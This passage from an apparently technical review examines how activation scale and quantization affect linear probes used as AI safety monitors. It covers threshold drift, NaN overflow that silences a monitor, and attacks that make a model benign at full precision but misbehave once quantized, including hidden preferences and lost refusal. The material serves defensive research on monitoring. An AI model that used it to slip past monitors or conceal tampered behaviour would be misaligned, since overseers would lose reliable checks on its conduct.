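Whitening might also remove most of the information the noise test was supposed to add beyond clean accuracy. In the two-class example, noise after whitening is proportional to the total spread of the scores along the probe's direction. Critical noise then depends only on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread, which also determines clean accuracy. Two layers with normally distributed scores and equal accuracy would therefore have the same critical noise.

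The choice of noise also matters for whole models. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim research report, found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to isotropic random directions than to random directions matched to the mean and covariance of real activations.

### When to use raw or rescaled noise

Reblitz-Richardson uses raw critical noise to measure how sensitive a probe is in practice to a disturbance of fixed size, and rescaled noise to compare how layers encode a concept. If some source of error adds noise of σ = 1 at every layer, the probe on larger activations in the example will keep 83% accuracy and the other only 67%, so an operator should prefer the first. But this would not show that its layer represents the concept more clearly, and the advantage would disappear if the error grew with the activations. Rounding error is not random noise, so neither measure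 predicts its effect directly.

Raw noise is also suitable for comparing two probes on the same activations, because the scale is the same for both.

The evidence for the size of the effect is narrow. The rescaled results come from one model with a billion parameters. OLMo-3 7B, a larger model in the same family, had a similar raw pattern at five checkpoints, with critical noise of about 2.0 in early layers and 10.0 in late ones, but Reblitz-Richardson did not rescale the noise for it. The probes detect moral vocabulary in short sentences, not deception or harmful intent. They also read averages over tokens, whereas many monitors read single tokens. The argument about scale applies to any linear probe, but the ratios of 7.1 and 2 may be different for other probes.

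Independent confirmation is also lacking. The nearest thing to a replication is *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), which trained separate probes for different kinds of moral concern and averaged over ten random draws of noise. Critical noise differed between model architectures but not reliably between concerns. Based on RMS rescaling, the paper attributes the difference between architectures to activation scale. *Output Dilution* (2026), which calls the original study companion work, applies the test to a model that routes each token through a few of many specialized sublayers. It also measures the natural scale of each component's output to help interpret the results.

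### The same problem in other measurements

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used the same raw noise level at every layer of a model. They added noise to attention and MLP outputs while the model read a sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The highest noise level at which the model could still answer simple comprehension questions was 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, a 68-fold difference.

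The researchers do not attribute this range to activation scale, but their results with a second disturbance, dropout, suggest that scale plays a part. Dropout sets random coordinates to zero and enlarges the rest, so its effect is proportional to the size of the activations. The highest tolerable dropout rates for the same two models were much closer, at 52% and 86%.

Steering has a similar problem. Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream, and they often set the vector's strength in raw units. A vector of length 5 is 10% of the stream's norm when that norm is 50, but about 2% when it is 245. Late layers can therefore seem harder to steer for the same reason they seem more robust to noise. To account for this, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the average norm at that layer. *Contrastive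 Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead sets the strength as a fraction of each token's own norm.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how raw units can contribute to a false trend across models. In the Qwen3 series, steering seemed to become more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the raw steering vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the stream's norm, with no steady relation to model size. The apparent trend also depended on the measure of success and on using a fixed layer and strength. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend, though correcting all three did not rule out a moderate increase with model size.

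The norm can also be the wrong unit for steering. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model along the difference between two class means. The difference was 33 to 59 long at the layers used, while the stream's norm was 244 to 391. A steering vector with the stream's norm would have been about seven times as long as the difference, so the researchers chose another reference scale.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a case where steering force was proportional to the activation norm. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at the later layer, and the model's output became incoherent. The paper attributes the incoherence to the larger force, but the force was the same fraction of the norm at both layers. Equal relative strength therefore doesn't guarantee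 equal effects, perhaps because the norm can grow faster than the differences that later computation relies on.

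## What rounding does to large activations and to probe readings

Outliers harm activation quantization because most quantizers set the step size, the spacing between allowed values, based on the largest value. An outlier therefore makes rounding coarser for the other values. Uniform growth doesn't have this effect, because the step size grows in proportion to the activations.

### How an outlier sets the step size

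The default quantizer of Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, is symmetric around zero and has the step size

s = max|x_j| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits and max|x_j| is the largest magnitude in the vector. At 4 bits the denominator is 7, so a coordinate can take 15 values, from −7s to 7s.

| Vector | Step | After 4-bit rounding | Error, whole vector | Error, last three coordinates |
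|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3.2, −1.6, 0.8) | 1 | (7, 3, −2, 1) | 6% | 13% |
| (70, 3.2, −1.6, 0.8) | 10 | (70, 0, 0, 0) | 5% | 100% |
| (56, 25.6, −12.8, 6.4) | 8 | (56, 24, −16, 8) | 6% | 13% |

Each percentage is the length of the error divided by the length of the original coordinates. In the second row, an outlier of 70 raises the step to 10, and every magnitude below 5 becomes zero. The percentage error for the whole vector still falls slightly, because the outlier supplies nearly all of the vector's length. A measure of total error can therefore be low even when rounding has erased everything else. The third row is the first multiplied by 8, so the step and the errors are also 8 times larger and both percentages are unchanged.

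The relevant property of a vector is its crest factor, C, which is its largest magnitude divided by its RMS. Rounding errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2 have a mean square of s²/12, so as a share of the vector's mean square the error is about

C² / (12 (2^(b−1) − 1)²)

Uniform growth doesn't change the crest factor, C. For a crest factor of 3.8 at 4 bits, the formula gives an error of 2.5%, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 2.1% to 2.6% for inputs with crest factors of 3.5 to 3.9. The formula fails for much larger crest factors, where most values round to zero and the error can't exceed the value itself.

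### One step per token or one per text

Outlier features and massive activations affect rounding differently, depending on which values share a rounding step. *PLoQ* (Tahmasebi, Pellauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for 4-bit activations, which gives each token its own step. With this method, an outlier feature makes rounding coarser at nearly every token, while a massive activation affects only the token that contains it.

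If all tokens share one rounding step, a single massive activation makes the rounding coarser for every token. Massive activations in Llama 2 7B reach about 2,600, so even at 8 bits the step would be 2,600/127, or about 20, and every value between -10 and 10 would round to zero.

Shared steps are still attractive because they are faster and more hardware supports them, according to *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025). The paper keeps the shared step but computes one MLP matrix at higher precision in the layers where extreme tokens appear and disappear.

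*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) rounded each set of activations using a single fixed step size. With 4-bit weights alone, the top search result changed in 20% to 30% of cases, depending on the weight quantizer. Also rounding activations to 8 bits raised this to 56% to 60%. The comparison doesn't show whether the single fixed step size caused the increase.

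### Formats with a fixed range

Uniform growth can distort a vector when the grid doesn't adapt. If the step stays at 1 and the range at −7 to 7, the vector (56, 25.6, −12.8, 6.4) becomes (7, 7, −7, 6), and its coordinates no longer have the same proportions. A separate fixed step for each layer allows for growth between layers, but an unusually large input can still exceed the range.

The gaps between the numbers a floating-point format can represent widen as the numbers get larger, so relative precision stays about the same until a number exceeds the format's maximum. That maximum is 65,504 for the 16-bit format fp16. Another 16-bit format, bf16, has three fewer bits of precision than fp16 but nearly the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

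Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that activations in Gemma-3-4B exceed the fp16 limit. When the model read the prompt, values were finite at block 3 of 34, but every stored vector at blocks 17, 26 and 34 contained only NaN ("not a number") values. Under standard floating-point rules, NaN is never greater than a threshold, so a monitor that flags high scores would flag nothing.

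### Rotating outliers away

Rotation methods spread an outlier over many coordinates before rounding. An orthogonal matrix R rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and a linear layer gives the same output if R acts on both its weights and its input:

Wx = (WR)(Rᵀx)

Software can compute WR in advance. The QuaRot method uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so each new coordinate mixes all the old ones equally. A four-coordinate Hadamard rotation turns (70, 3.2, −1.6, 0.8) into (36.2, 32.2, 37, 34.6) and cuts the 4-bit step from 10 to 5.3. Rounding and rotating back gives about (71.4, 2.6, −2.6, 2.6). The errors are still substantial, but the small coordinates no longer round to zero. The gain is much larger in a vector with 4,096 coordinates, where an outlier of 70 changes each rotated coordinate by only about 1.1.

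Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured crest factors at the inputs of linear layers in five models. The averages were 7.5 to 47 before rotation and 3.5 to 3.9 after full rotation. The input to the last matrix of the MLP was the most extreme. Without rotation, 93% to 98% of its values became zero at 4 bits, and those values accounted for 19% to 31% of its squared length. After full rotation, the values that became zero accounted for 0.5%.

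A partial rotation can leave outliers behind. QuaRot has no Hadamard matrix for the full width of one input in Qwen3-4B, and rotating that input in 19 blocks left a crest factor of 7. A full-width rotation cut the accuracy loss on TriviaQA from 11.2 percentage points to 6.0.

Choosing the rotation in advance is also limiting because the dominant directions vary between prompts, as Tahmasebi and colleagues found. Extracting a few directions separately for each prompt improved perplexity on all six models they tested. If the rounding error also depends on the prompt, it could shift a probe's scores more on some kinds of text than on others.

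Rotation can also break a probe without any rounding. Some methods rotate the residual stream itself by building R into every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A probe trained before the rotation then applies its weights to the wrong coordinates. Applying the same rotation to the probe's weights restores the score exactly, because (Rᵀw)·(Rᵀx) = w·x.

### From an activation error to a score

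A rounding error ε in an activation vector changes the probe's score by w·ε, just as added noise would. Independent random errors mostly cancel in this sum, but if the errors line up with w, the change can be as large as ‖w‖‖ε‖.

Errors from rounding to zero can line up in this way, because each error is minus the value that was rounded away. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 coordinates and ignores an outlier coordinate that is always 70. Each of the 100 coordinates is 1 in harmful examples and 0 in harmless ones, so harmful examples score 10 and harmless ones score 0. With 4-bit rounding the step is 10, so every 1 rounds to 0 and both classes score 0. If each error still had size 1 but a random sign, the harmful score would average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe would separate the classes almost perfectly.

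Errors can also move every score by the same amount. In the earlier example, harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful ones a mean of 1, and both a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 1.16 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and recall of 37%. A shift of 0.3 in either direction leaves the AUROC at 0.92 but has a large effect at that threshold:

| Shift in every score | False-positive rate | Recall |
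|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| +0.3 | 4.2% | 61% |
| −0.3 | 0.2% | 18% |

### Rounding compared with random noise

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether the pattern of rounding errors matters as well as their size. They rounded the residual stream at one block, let the rest of the model run, and measured what the model could still do. Their "probes" are behavioural tasks built from random tokens, not linear classifiers. In the induction task, the model has to copy the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In the retrieval task, it has to recall the value paired with a key.

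The controls replaced the rounding error with other errors of matched size. Gaussian noise had the same mean square in each coordinate. A sign-randomized version kept the exact size of every error and flipped its sign at random. They also rounded the stream in a randomly rotated basis. The table shows the share of accuracy that remained, as medians over model families at three depths:

| Change to the residual stream | Induction | Retrieval |
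|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 0.681 | 0.272 |
| 3-bit rounding | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian noise matched to 3-bit error | 0.681 | 0.219 |
| 3-bit error with random signs | 0.695 | 0.188 |
| 3-bit rounding in a rotated basis | 0.980 | 0.694 |

At 3 bits the quantizer has seven levels and rounds every value smaller than a sixth of the largest to zero. This rounding eliminated almost all induction ability, while noise of the same size left two-thirds of it. Randomizing the signs of the rounding errors changes neither their sizes nor the coordinates they affect, so the extra damage must come from the pattern of signs. Performance recovered gradually as the researchers randomized more of the signs. The rotation result is less specific evidence for this, because rotation makes the errors smaller as well as less organized.

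Real rounding error sometimes does less damage than matched noise. In a second set of experiments, the researchers rounded the input to every linear layer to 4 bits after a rotation. Matched Gaussian noise did 0.81 to 1.21 times as much damage to induction as rounding. On closed-book questions, which test facts stored in the weights, noise did more damage. Llama-3.2-3B lost 227 of its 777 correct answers with rounding, 242 with random signs and 506 with Gaussian noise.

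The study supports the idea that deletion can be worse than noise when there are outliers. But it didn't measure w·ε for any classifier, so it doesn't show how far a monitor's scores would move.

### Weight error, activation error and accumulation

Weight-only quantization rounds the weights but not the activations. If it changes a weight matrix from W to W + E, the matrix's output changes by Eh, where h is the normalized input. Normalization removes uniform growth from h, so a larger residual stream norm doesn't by itself increase the error.

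In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that texts with larger residual stream norms tended to have smaller quantization errors. They ran 10,000 web texts through four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured how much quantization worsened the models' predictions on each text. For 3-bit weights, the average correlation between this error and the text's residual norm at the last layer was between −0.66 and −0.80, depending on the model.

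They explain this by the learned gains in RMSNorm, which in the last few layers are often smallest for the largest outliers. Suppose the gains are (0.1, 1, 1). The vector (10, 1, 1) has a norm of 10.1 before RMSNorm and 0.3 after it. The vector (2, 1, 1) has a norm of 2.4 before and 1.0 after, so it magnifies errors in the next weight matrix about three times as much. Texts with fewer outliers therefore have smaller residual stream norms but larger inputs to the quantized weights.

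Activation quantization adds a second error by rounding h itself. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that on two Llama models, 4-bit activations increased perplexity about twice as much as quantizing the weights and the stored attention keys and values. These methods round the copy that enters each matrix, so the residual stream can stay in floating point. In that case, the error reaches a probe on the stream only through what the sublayers add.

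Those additions carry errors forward. Like the updates themselves, the errors add up faster if they point the same way. Later sublayers also compute their updates from inputs that already contain errors. When Chang and colleagues restored only the later layers' weights to 16 bits, perplexity barely improved, which suggests that much of the error had already built up in the activations.

*PhaseQuant* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a harsher case, in which the quantizer rounds the residual stream after each layer. A feature of size 3.2 survives when the largest coordinate is 7, but is rounded to zero if the next layer adds an outlier of 70. Rotation helps spread the outlier, but it doesn't make the update smaller relative to the old stream. Rotating back doesn't shorten the error either. The paper therefore uses 8-bit activations where massive activations appear or disappear and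 4-bit activations elsewhere, which improved perplexity in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. When each token has its own step size, the problem is worst at tokens with massive activations, and most monitors don't read those tokens.

Very low precision may cause a different kind of failure. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, compared the main directions of weight-quantization error in Llama 3.1 8B with the 50 main directions of its normal activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits. Two random sets of 50 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score only about 0.01 on their measure, so even the 4-bit error seems to favour directions the model uses, although they describe it as resembling random noise.

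### Can probes still work on quantized models?

A quantized model could keep the information a probe needs but represent it along a different direction. A new probe trained on the quantized model would then work, while the old one would fail. Most evidence on truthfulness concerns new probes.

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used the AWQ and GPTQ methods for 4-bit weights and two versions of AQLM for 2-bit weights. At 4 bits, most models were nearly as good as the originals at judging simple statements true or false. Llama 3.1 8B was right about 97.2% of affirmative statements at full precision and 95.1% with AWQ, but its two 2-bit versions scored 85.1% and 68.5%.

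They then trained logistic regression probes at every layer of the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its 4-bit AWQ version. Each probe read the last token before the model's answer. They trained the probes on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, tested them on a sixth, and averaged the results over all six choices of test topic. In both models, accuracy rose steeply up to the middle layers and then stayed near 100%, with the prompts that told the model to lie and with the one that told it to be honest.

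Probes can therefore still easily detect the truth of simple statements after 4-bit quantization, even when the model answers falsely. But the paper describes training probes on each model's activations, not reusing a probe from the original model on the quantized version. The probes also detect whether a statement is true, not whether the model intends to deceive.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the most direct test. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts a model should refuse, then changed the models and applied the same probes without retraining.

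| Change to the model | Test results | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or 4-bit NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| Weight-only GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% |

LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, damaged far more probes than quantization did. No probe fell below an AUROC of 0.70 after quantization alone. The effect of quantization was nearly the same across the six layers tested, from layer 4 to layer 24, so the larger activations of later layers did not make their probes noticeably more fragile. However, the 840 quantization results are not independent, because they include five versions of each probe, and Duan tested no model with 4-bit activations.

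Smaller tests gave mostly similar results. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), the separation between harmful and harmless content in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes its probes for privacy attacks as "largely robust" to the level of quantization.

Rounding can measurably shift a probe's direction without ruining the probe. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculated a difference-of-means direction for refusal in Qwen2.5 1.5B before and after simulated weight quantization. The cosine between the two directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions from two random halves of the data had a cosine of 0.980, so sampling error doesn't fully explain the 0.965. A cosine of 0.965 is an angle of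 about 15 degrees, and a probe that kept the old direction would still capture 96.5% of the distance between the new class means.

Rounding may do more damage to more detailed readings of the activations. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features. In Gemma 2 2B, 7-bit rounding slightly improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, but degraded 18.7% of the active features. Good text prediction is therefore weak evidence that rounding preserved a particular internal signal.

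### Threshold drift

None of these studies reports the false-positive rate when an operator applies a threshold set on the full-precision model to a 4-bit model. Duan recorded recall at fixed false-positive rates for the safety probes, but the published figures combine the effects of quantization and fine-tuning. Researchers also normally set a new threshold when they calculate this kind of recall, which would hide any drift.

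Khatri did check individual decisions, but for changes in number format and batch size (the number of texts processed together). He trained 768 sentiment and spam classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma-3-4B. On prompts, only 0.076% of their decisions changed between settings. On generated text, 12.9% changed when the model's tokens differed between settings, and about 0.1% when the tokens matched. Rounding can therefore affect a monitor indirectly, by changing what the model writes. Low-bit quantization disturbs the model more than these formats do, so it probably changes the text more often.

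Varshney uses constructed data, rather than a quantized model, to show that AUROC can miss drift. A large shift in every score left the AUROC at 0.804, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, resetting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

Varshney recommends distinguishing these problems by running the same examples through both models and fitting a line that predicts the quantized score from the original one. A slope of 1 with a nonzero intercept indicates a shift, while a lower slope with more scatter indicates a weaker signal, which may require a new probe. Varshney knew of no study of interpretability under compression that had made this comparison.

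## Tampering that appears only after quantization

Developers and auditors usually test a model at 16-bit precision, but many people run 4-bit copies, often made by third parties. Quantization changes the weights, so a clean audit of the original doesn't show that the copy is safe. *Widening the Gap*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that an attacker can release a model that seems benign at full precision but misbehaves once users quantize it, even with widely used methods. This tampering involves outliers placed in the model's weights, not the outlier features or massive activations of the residual stream. There is no evidence that the natural growth of activations with depth causes this tampering or makes it easier.

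A full-precision audit can also mislead when there is no attacker, because ordinary quantization sometimes changes a model's behaviour substantially.

### A hidden preference at two precisions

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5 7B a preference for pandas. They instructed one copy of the model to prefer pandas, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned other copies on 7,500 of the resulting lists. The lists never mention pandas, but the fine-tuned models acquired the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. They fine-tuned control models on number lists from a copy without the instruction.

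The researchers then asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and averaged the probability P that the answer was "panda". Subtracting the controls' average at the same precision removes any effect of quantization that all the models share. The net strength of the preference is this difference relative to its 16-bit value:

R = (P_model − P_controls at the tested precision) / (P_model − P_controls at 16 bits)

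They compared two quantizers, HQQ (Half-Quadratic Quantization) and NF4, and trained the preference twice with different random seeds:

| Precision | Controls | Models with the preference | Net strength R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 8-bit HQQ | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 1.10, 1.03 |
| 4-bit HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 |

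HQQ and NF4 both rounded the same layers to 4 bits in groups of 64 weights, and the sizes of their errors differed by only about 4%. Yet HQQ strengthened the preference, while NF4 removed about 70% of it. An audit of the 16-bit model would have underestimated the preference in the HQQ file and overestimated it in the NF4 file.

The arrangement of the errors mattered as much as their size. When Masud and Shefa randomly shuffled HQQ's errors within each group, without changing their sizes, the net strength ranged from 0.22 to 1.58. A preference learned from text that openly mentioned pandas varied much less, from 0.98 to 1.19 across the quantizers. The reason for this difference is unclear, because subliminal training also changed the weights more. The study covers one model and one harmless preference, so a harmful behaviour might respond differently.

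### How a direction can survive while behaviour changes

Masud and Shefa also looked for the preference in the activations. Using 200 neutral number prompts, they subtracted the original model's average activation at layer 14, halfway through the network, from that of the fine-tuned model. The result is a direction much like that of a difference-of-means probe. After 4-bit HQQ quantization, this direction kept roughly 90% of its orientation and more than 93% of its strength. It survived random noise of the same size as the rounding error about equally well. But HQQ raised the probability of "panda" by up to 16 percentage points, while the noise lowered it by 1 to 22 points.

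This is possible because the later layers transform the layer-14 vector further before the model answers, so a change that barely affects a probe's output may strongly affect the answer. Suppose the preference shifts the layer-14 activation by (10, 0), and the later layers turn a shift of (a, b) into 0.18a − 0.25b of extra log-odds for "panda". The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Without the preference, the log-odds of "panda" are −1.6, which is a probability of 17%. The preference adds 0.18 × 10 = 1.8, which raises the probability to 55%.

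Suppose quantization changes the shift to (9.5, 4.6). The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.90, and a probe that reads the first coordinate keeps 95% of its signal. But the later layers now add only 0.56, so the probability falls to 26%. A shift to (9.5, −4.6) would have had the same cosine but raised the probability to 78% instead.

Quantization can also change how the model uses an activation without changing the activation itself. In one test, Masud and Shefa rounded only the output layer to 3 bits. This layer converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The probability of "panda" fell from 53–56% to 41–42% in the models with the preference and stayed near 17% in the original model. Because the rest of the network was untouched, the residual stream for any given prompt was the same as before, and a probe on that prompt would have given the same score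 despite the change in behaviour.

These measurements do not test a monitor. The researchers did not train a classifier, and they measured the direction on number prompts instead of questions about animals. They also measured it under HQQ and noise but not under NF4, which weakened the preference most.

Activations can also shift along a direction without a matching change in behaviour. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how far activations lay along the refusal direction, which is associated with declining a request. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 3B had a projection 0.80 lower than the original's and continued into harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often. With jailbreak prompts and no forced opening, the projection fell further,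 by 1.42, but compliance did not change significantly. The two settings used different prompts, which may explain part of the contrast.

### Quality scores and internal diagnostics

A common shortcut is to approve a quantized model if its answer quality holds up. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and precision, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The paper classed a combination as a hidden danger if answer quality improved or fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points.

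Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality. Seven of the nine were among the 11 checkpoints made with AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose by 8.5 points and refusal fell by 68 points. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 90% of labels and left all ten classifications unchanged, though no human checked them.

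Kadadekar then tried to identify the dangerous checkpoints using four internal measurements, which the paper calls probes. Each probe gives one result per checkpoint, not one per input.

| Internal measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in the entropy (spread) of the first token's probabilities | Did not separate dangerous checkpoints from others (p = 0.61) |
| Change in the refusal direction | Cosine with the original above 0.97 in every quantized checkpoint; no separation (p = 0.61) |
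| Change in the model's confidence | No separation (p ≥ 0.79) |
| Rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts | 1.39 times the error in other neurons, but no separation (p = 0.98) |

The test covered only 17 checkpoints, six of them unquantized, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It also doesn't show that monitors fail on these models. Duan's frozen probes, some of which detected harmful prompts, lost very little AUROC under AWQ and GPTQ. A probe that still detects harmful requests would be especially useful on a model that no longer refuses them.

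Kadadekar's behavioural measure did better. It combined four changes in the wording and length of refusals into one score, which flagged all ten problem cases and placed 23 of the 45 non-baseline combinations in a low-risk group. The score was tuned on the same models, so it needs testing on other models.

### Repairing the quantized model

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require knowing whether or how a model has been attacked. It uses the full-precision model as a reference for what the quantized model should compute.

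Comparing the two models' activations layer by layer would mix each layer's own error with errors from earlier layers. ReQOR therefore runs the quantized model, records the input x to each linear module (a weight matrix and any constants added to its output), and gives that same input to both versions of the module:

c(x) = f_full(x) − f_quantized(x)

It collects these differences on 50 harmless prompts, with up to 16 generated tokens each, and finds the directions in which they are largest. A projection matrix P keeps only those directions, and the repaired module calculates

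f_repaired(x) = f_quantized(x) + c(x)P

If the difference is (3, 0.2) and P keeps only the first coordinate, the repair restores the 3 and leaves an error of 0.2. Adding two small matrices to each module gives the same result, so the full-precision weights are not needed once the repair is built.

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR on tampered versions of four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The tampering was meant to make the models insert a brand name, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Restoring every observed direction cut the average attack success rate below 4% in most settings, and the highest remaining rate was 11.3%. In a separate test on the outlier-based attack, the rate fell from 68.2% to 0.3%, or to 6.9% when ReQOR restored only 32 directions per module. Three other defences left the rate between 59% and 69%.

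In three representative settings, restoring the 32 largest directions reduced attack success to zero, while restoring 32 random directions left most of it in place.

The full repair raised the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. The 32-bit originals take 9.74 GiB, so 16-bit versions would take about 4.87 GiB, and the fully repaired models save no memory compared with those. The 32-direction version takes only 2.90 GiB.

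ReQOR assumes that the full-precision model behaves well. If it doesn't, ReQOR would restore its bad behaviour too. The defender also needs both the full-precision and quantized models, so someone who has only downloaded a 4-bit file can't use the method. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to hide the differences on harmless prompts.

ReQOR is not a detector either. In the same three settings, tampered models had larger differences than clean ones, and these were concentrated in fewer directions, but a defender normally has no clean copy for comparison. The researchers also compared whole residual streams, dividing each difference by the norm of the full-precision vector. This cancels uniform growth, but it could miss changes in the ordinary coordinates at a token with a massive activation.

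### Checks for a monitoring team

These findings suggest several checks, with different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Test the behaviour of the exact file that users will run | Tested: reveals changes that 16-bit audits and quality scores miss |
| Give both precisions the same prompts, with an 8-bit version as a control | Tested for refusal |
| Compare a probe's individual verdicts on identical text | Tested across number formats and batch sizes, but not on low-bit weights |
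| Reset the probe's threshold using the quantized model's activations | Tested after other model updates; an inference for quantization |
| Use changes in a probe's scores to detect tampering | Inference only |

The audit has to cover the particular file because two files quantized to the same number of bits can behave differently. Kaya found that AWQ reproduced the increase in harmful content in Qwen2.5 3B, but not the drop in compliance that the default 4-bit quantizer caused in Llama 3.2 3B. Q4_K_M, a common format for running models locally, changed neither model significantly. If users quantize a model themselves, its developer can at least test the methods they are most likely to use.

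The 8-bit control is necessary because tiny numerical changes can alter individual answers. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit versions changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence of a problem, and the team should look for a net change. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit model stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13 others. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so the drop in compliance wasn't a clear safety improvement.

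Probe comparisons should begin with identical text, so that any difference comes from the activations rather than from what each model wrote. A second comparison, on each model's own answers, would then also include the effect of changes in the text. Khatri found that changes in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because new errors and new correct answers partly cancelled each other out.

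The best evidence for resetting thresholds comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). Shire and Kim set probe thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate, then replaced the models with updated releases. One false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, even though AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 main comparisons. In the nine first-phase comparisons, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts run through the new model brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. None of these updates was a quantization, but the procedure applies to any change in the scores.

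The number of prompts limits the precision of this check. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a true rate of 1%, a team should expect about 10 false alarms, give or take 3. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a rise to 15% but not a rise to 1.3%.

The behavioural audit should come before the threshold reset. If a tampered model misbehaves on ordinary prompts, the supposedly harmless calibration set will include activations from that misbehaviour. Those activations could then count as normal under the new threshold.

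### Deception probes on tampered models

No one appears to have published a test of a deception probe on a model altered to misbehave only after quantization. The closest studies each leave out part of the problem.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that using a 4-bit base model did not affect a lie detector's AUROC at 8 or 70 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues found that new truth probes worked on 4-bit Llama. Neither study used tampered models. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that ordinary 4-bit quantization made a model deceive more often on DeceptionBench, but it measured the model's answers, not a probe's performance.

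*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* included an altered model, Dolphin 2.9, whose safety training had been changed before quantization. The method flagged it at both 16 and 4 bits because its harmful and harmless activations were only 1.32 standard deviations apart at each precision. The change was therefore already visible in the 16-bit model.

A direct test would need a clean model and a tampered one, each at full precision and quantized. Researchers would apply the same frozen probe and threshold to all four versions and compare recall and false-positive rates. They could measure the effect of ordinary rounding from the change between the two clean versions, and attribute any further change between the tampered versions to the tampering.

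The result might depend on which layer the probe reads. On a fixed prompt, a probe at layer 14 cannot detect a change confined to later layers, just as it could not detect the rounding of the output layer in the panda experiment. It could respond only after the altered model had generated different text and processed that text through its earlier layers.

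## Choosing the layers for a deception or intent detector

A layer suits a detector if its activations contain the relevant information, a linear probe can read that information, and the probe still works in situations unlike its training data. A layer can meet only some of these conditions. For example, several recent deception probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but performed poorly on new tasks.

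### Present, readable and transferable

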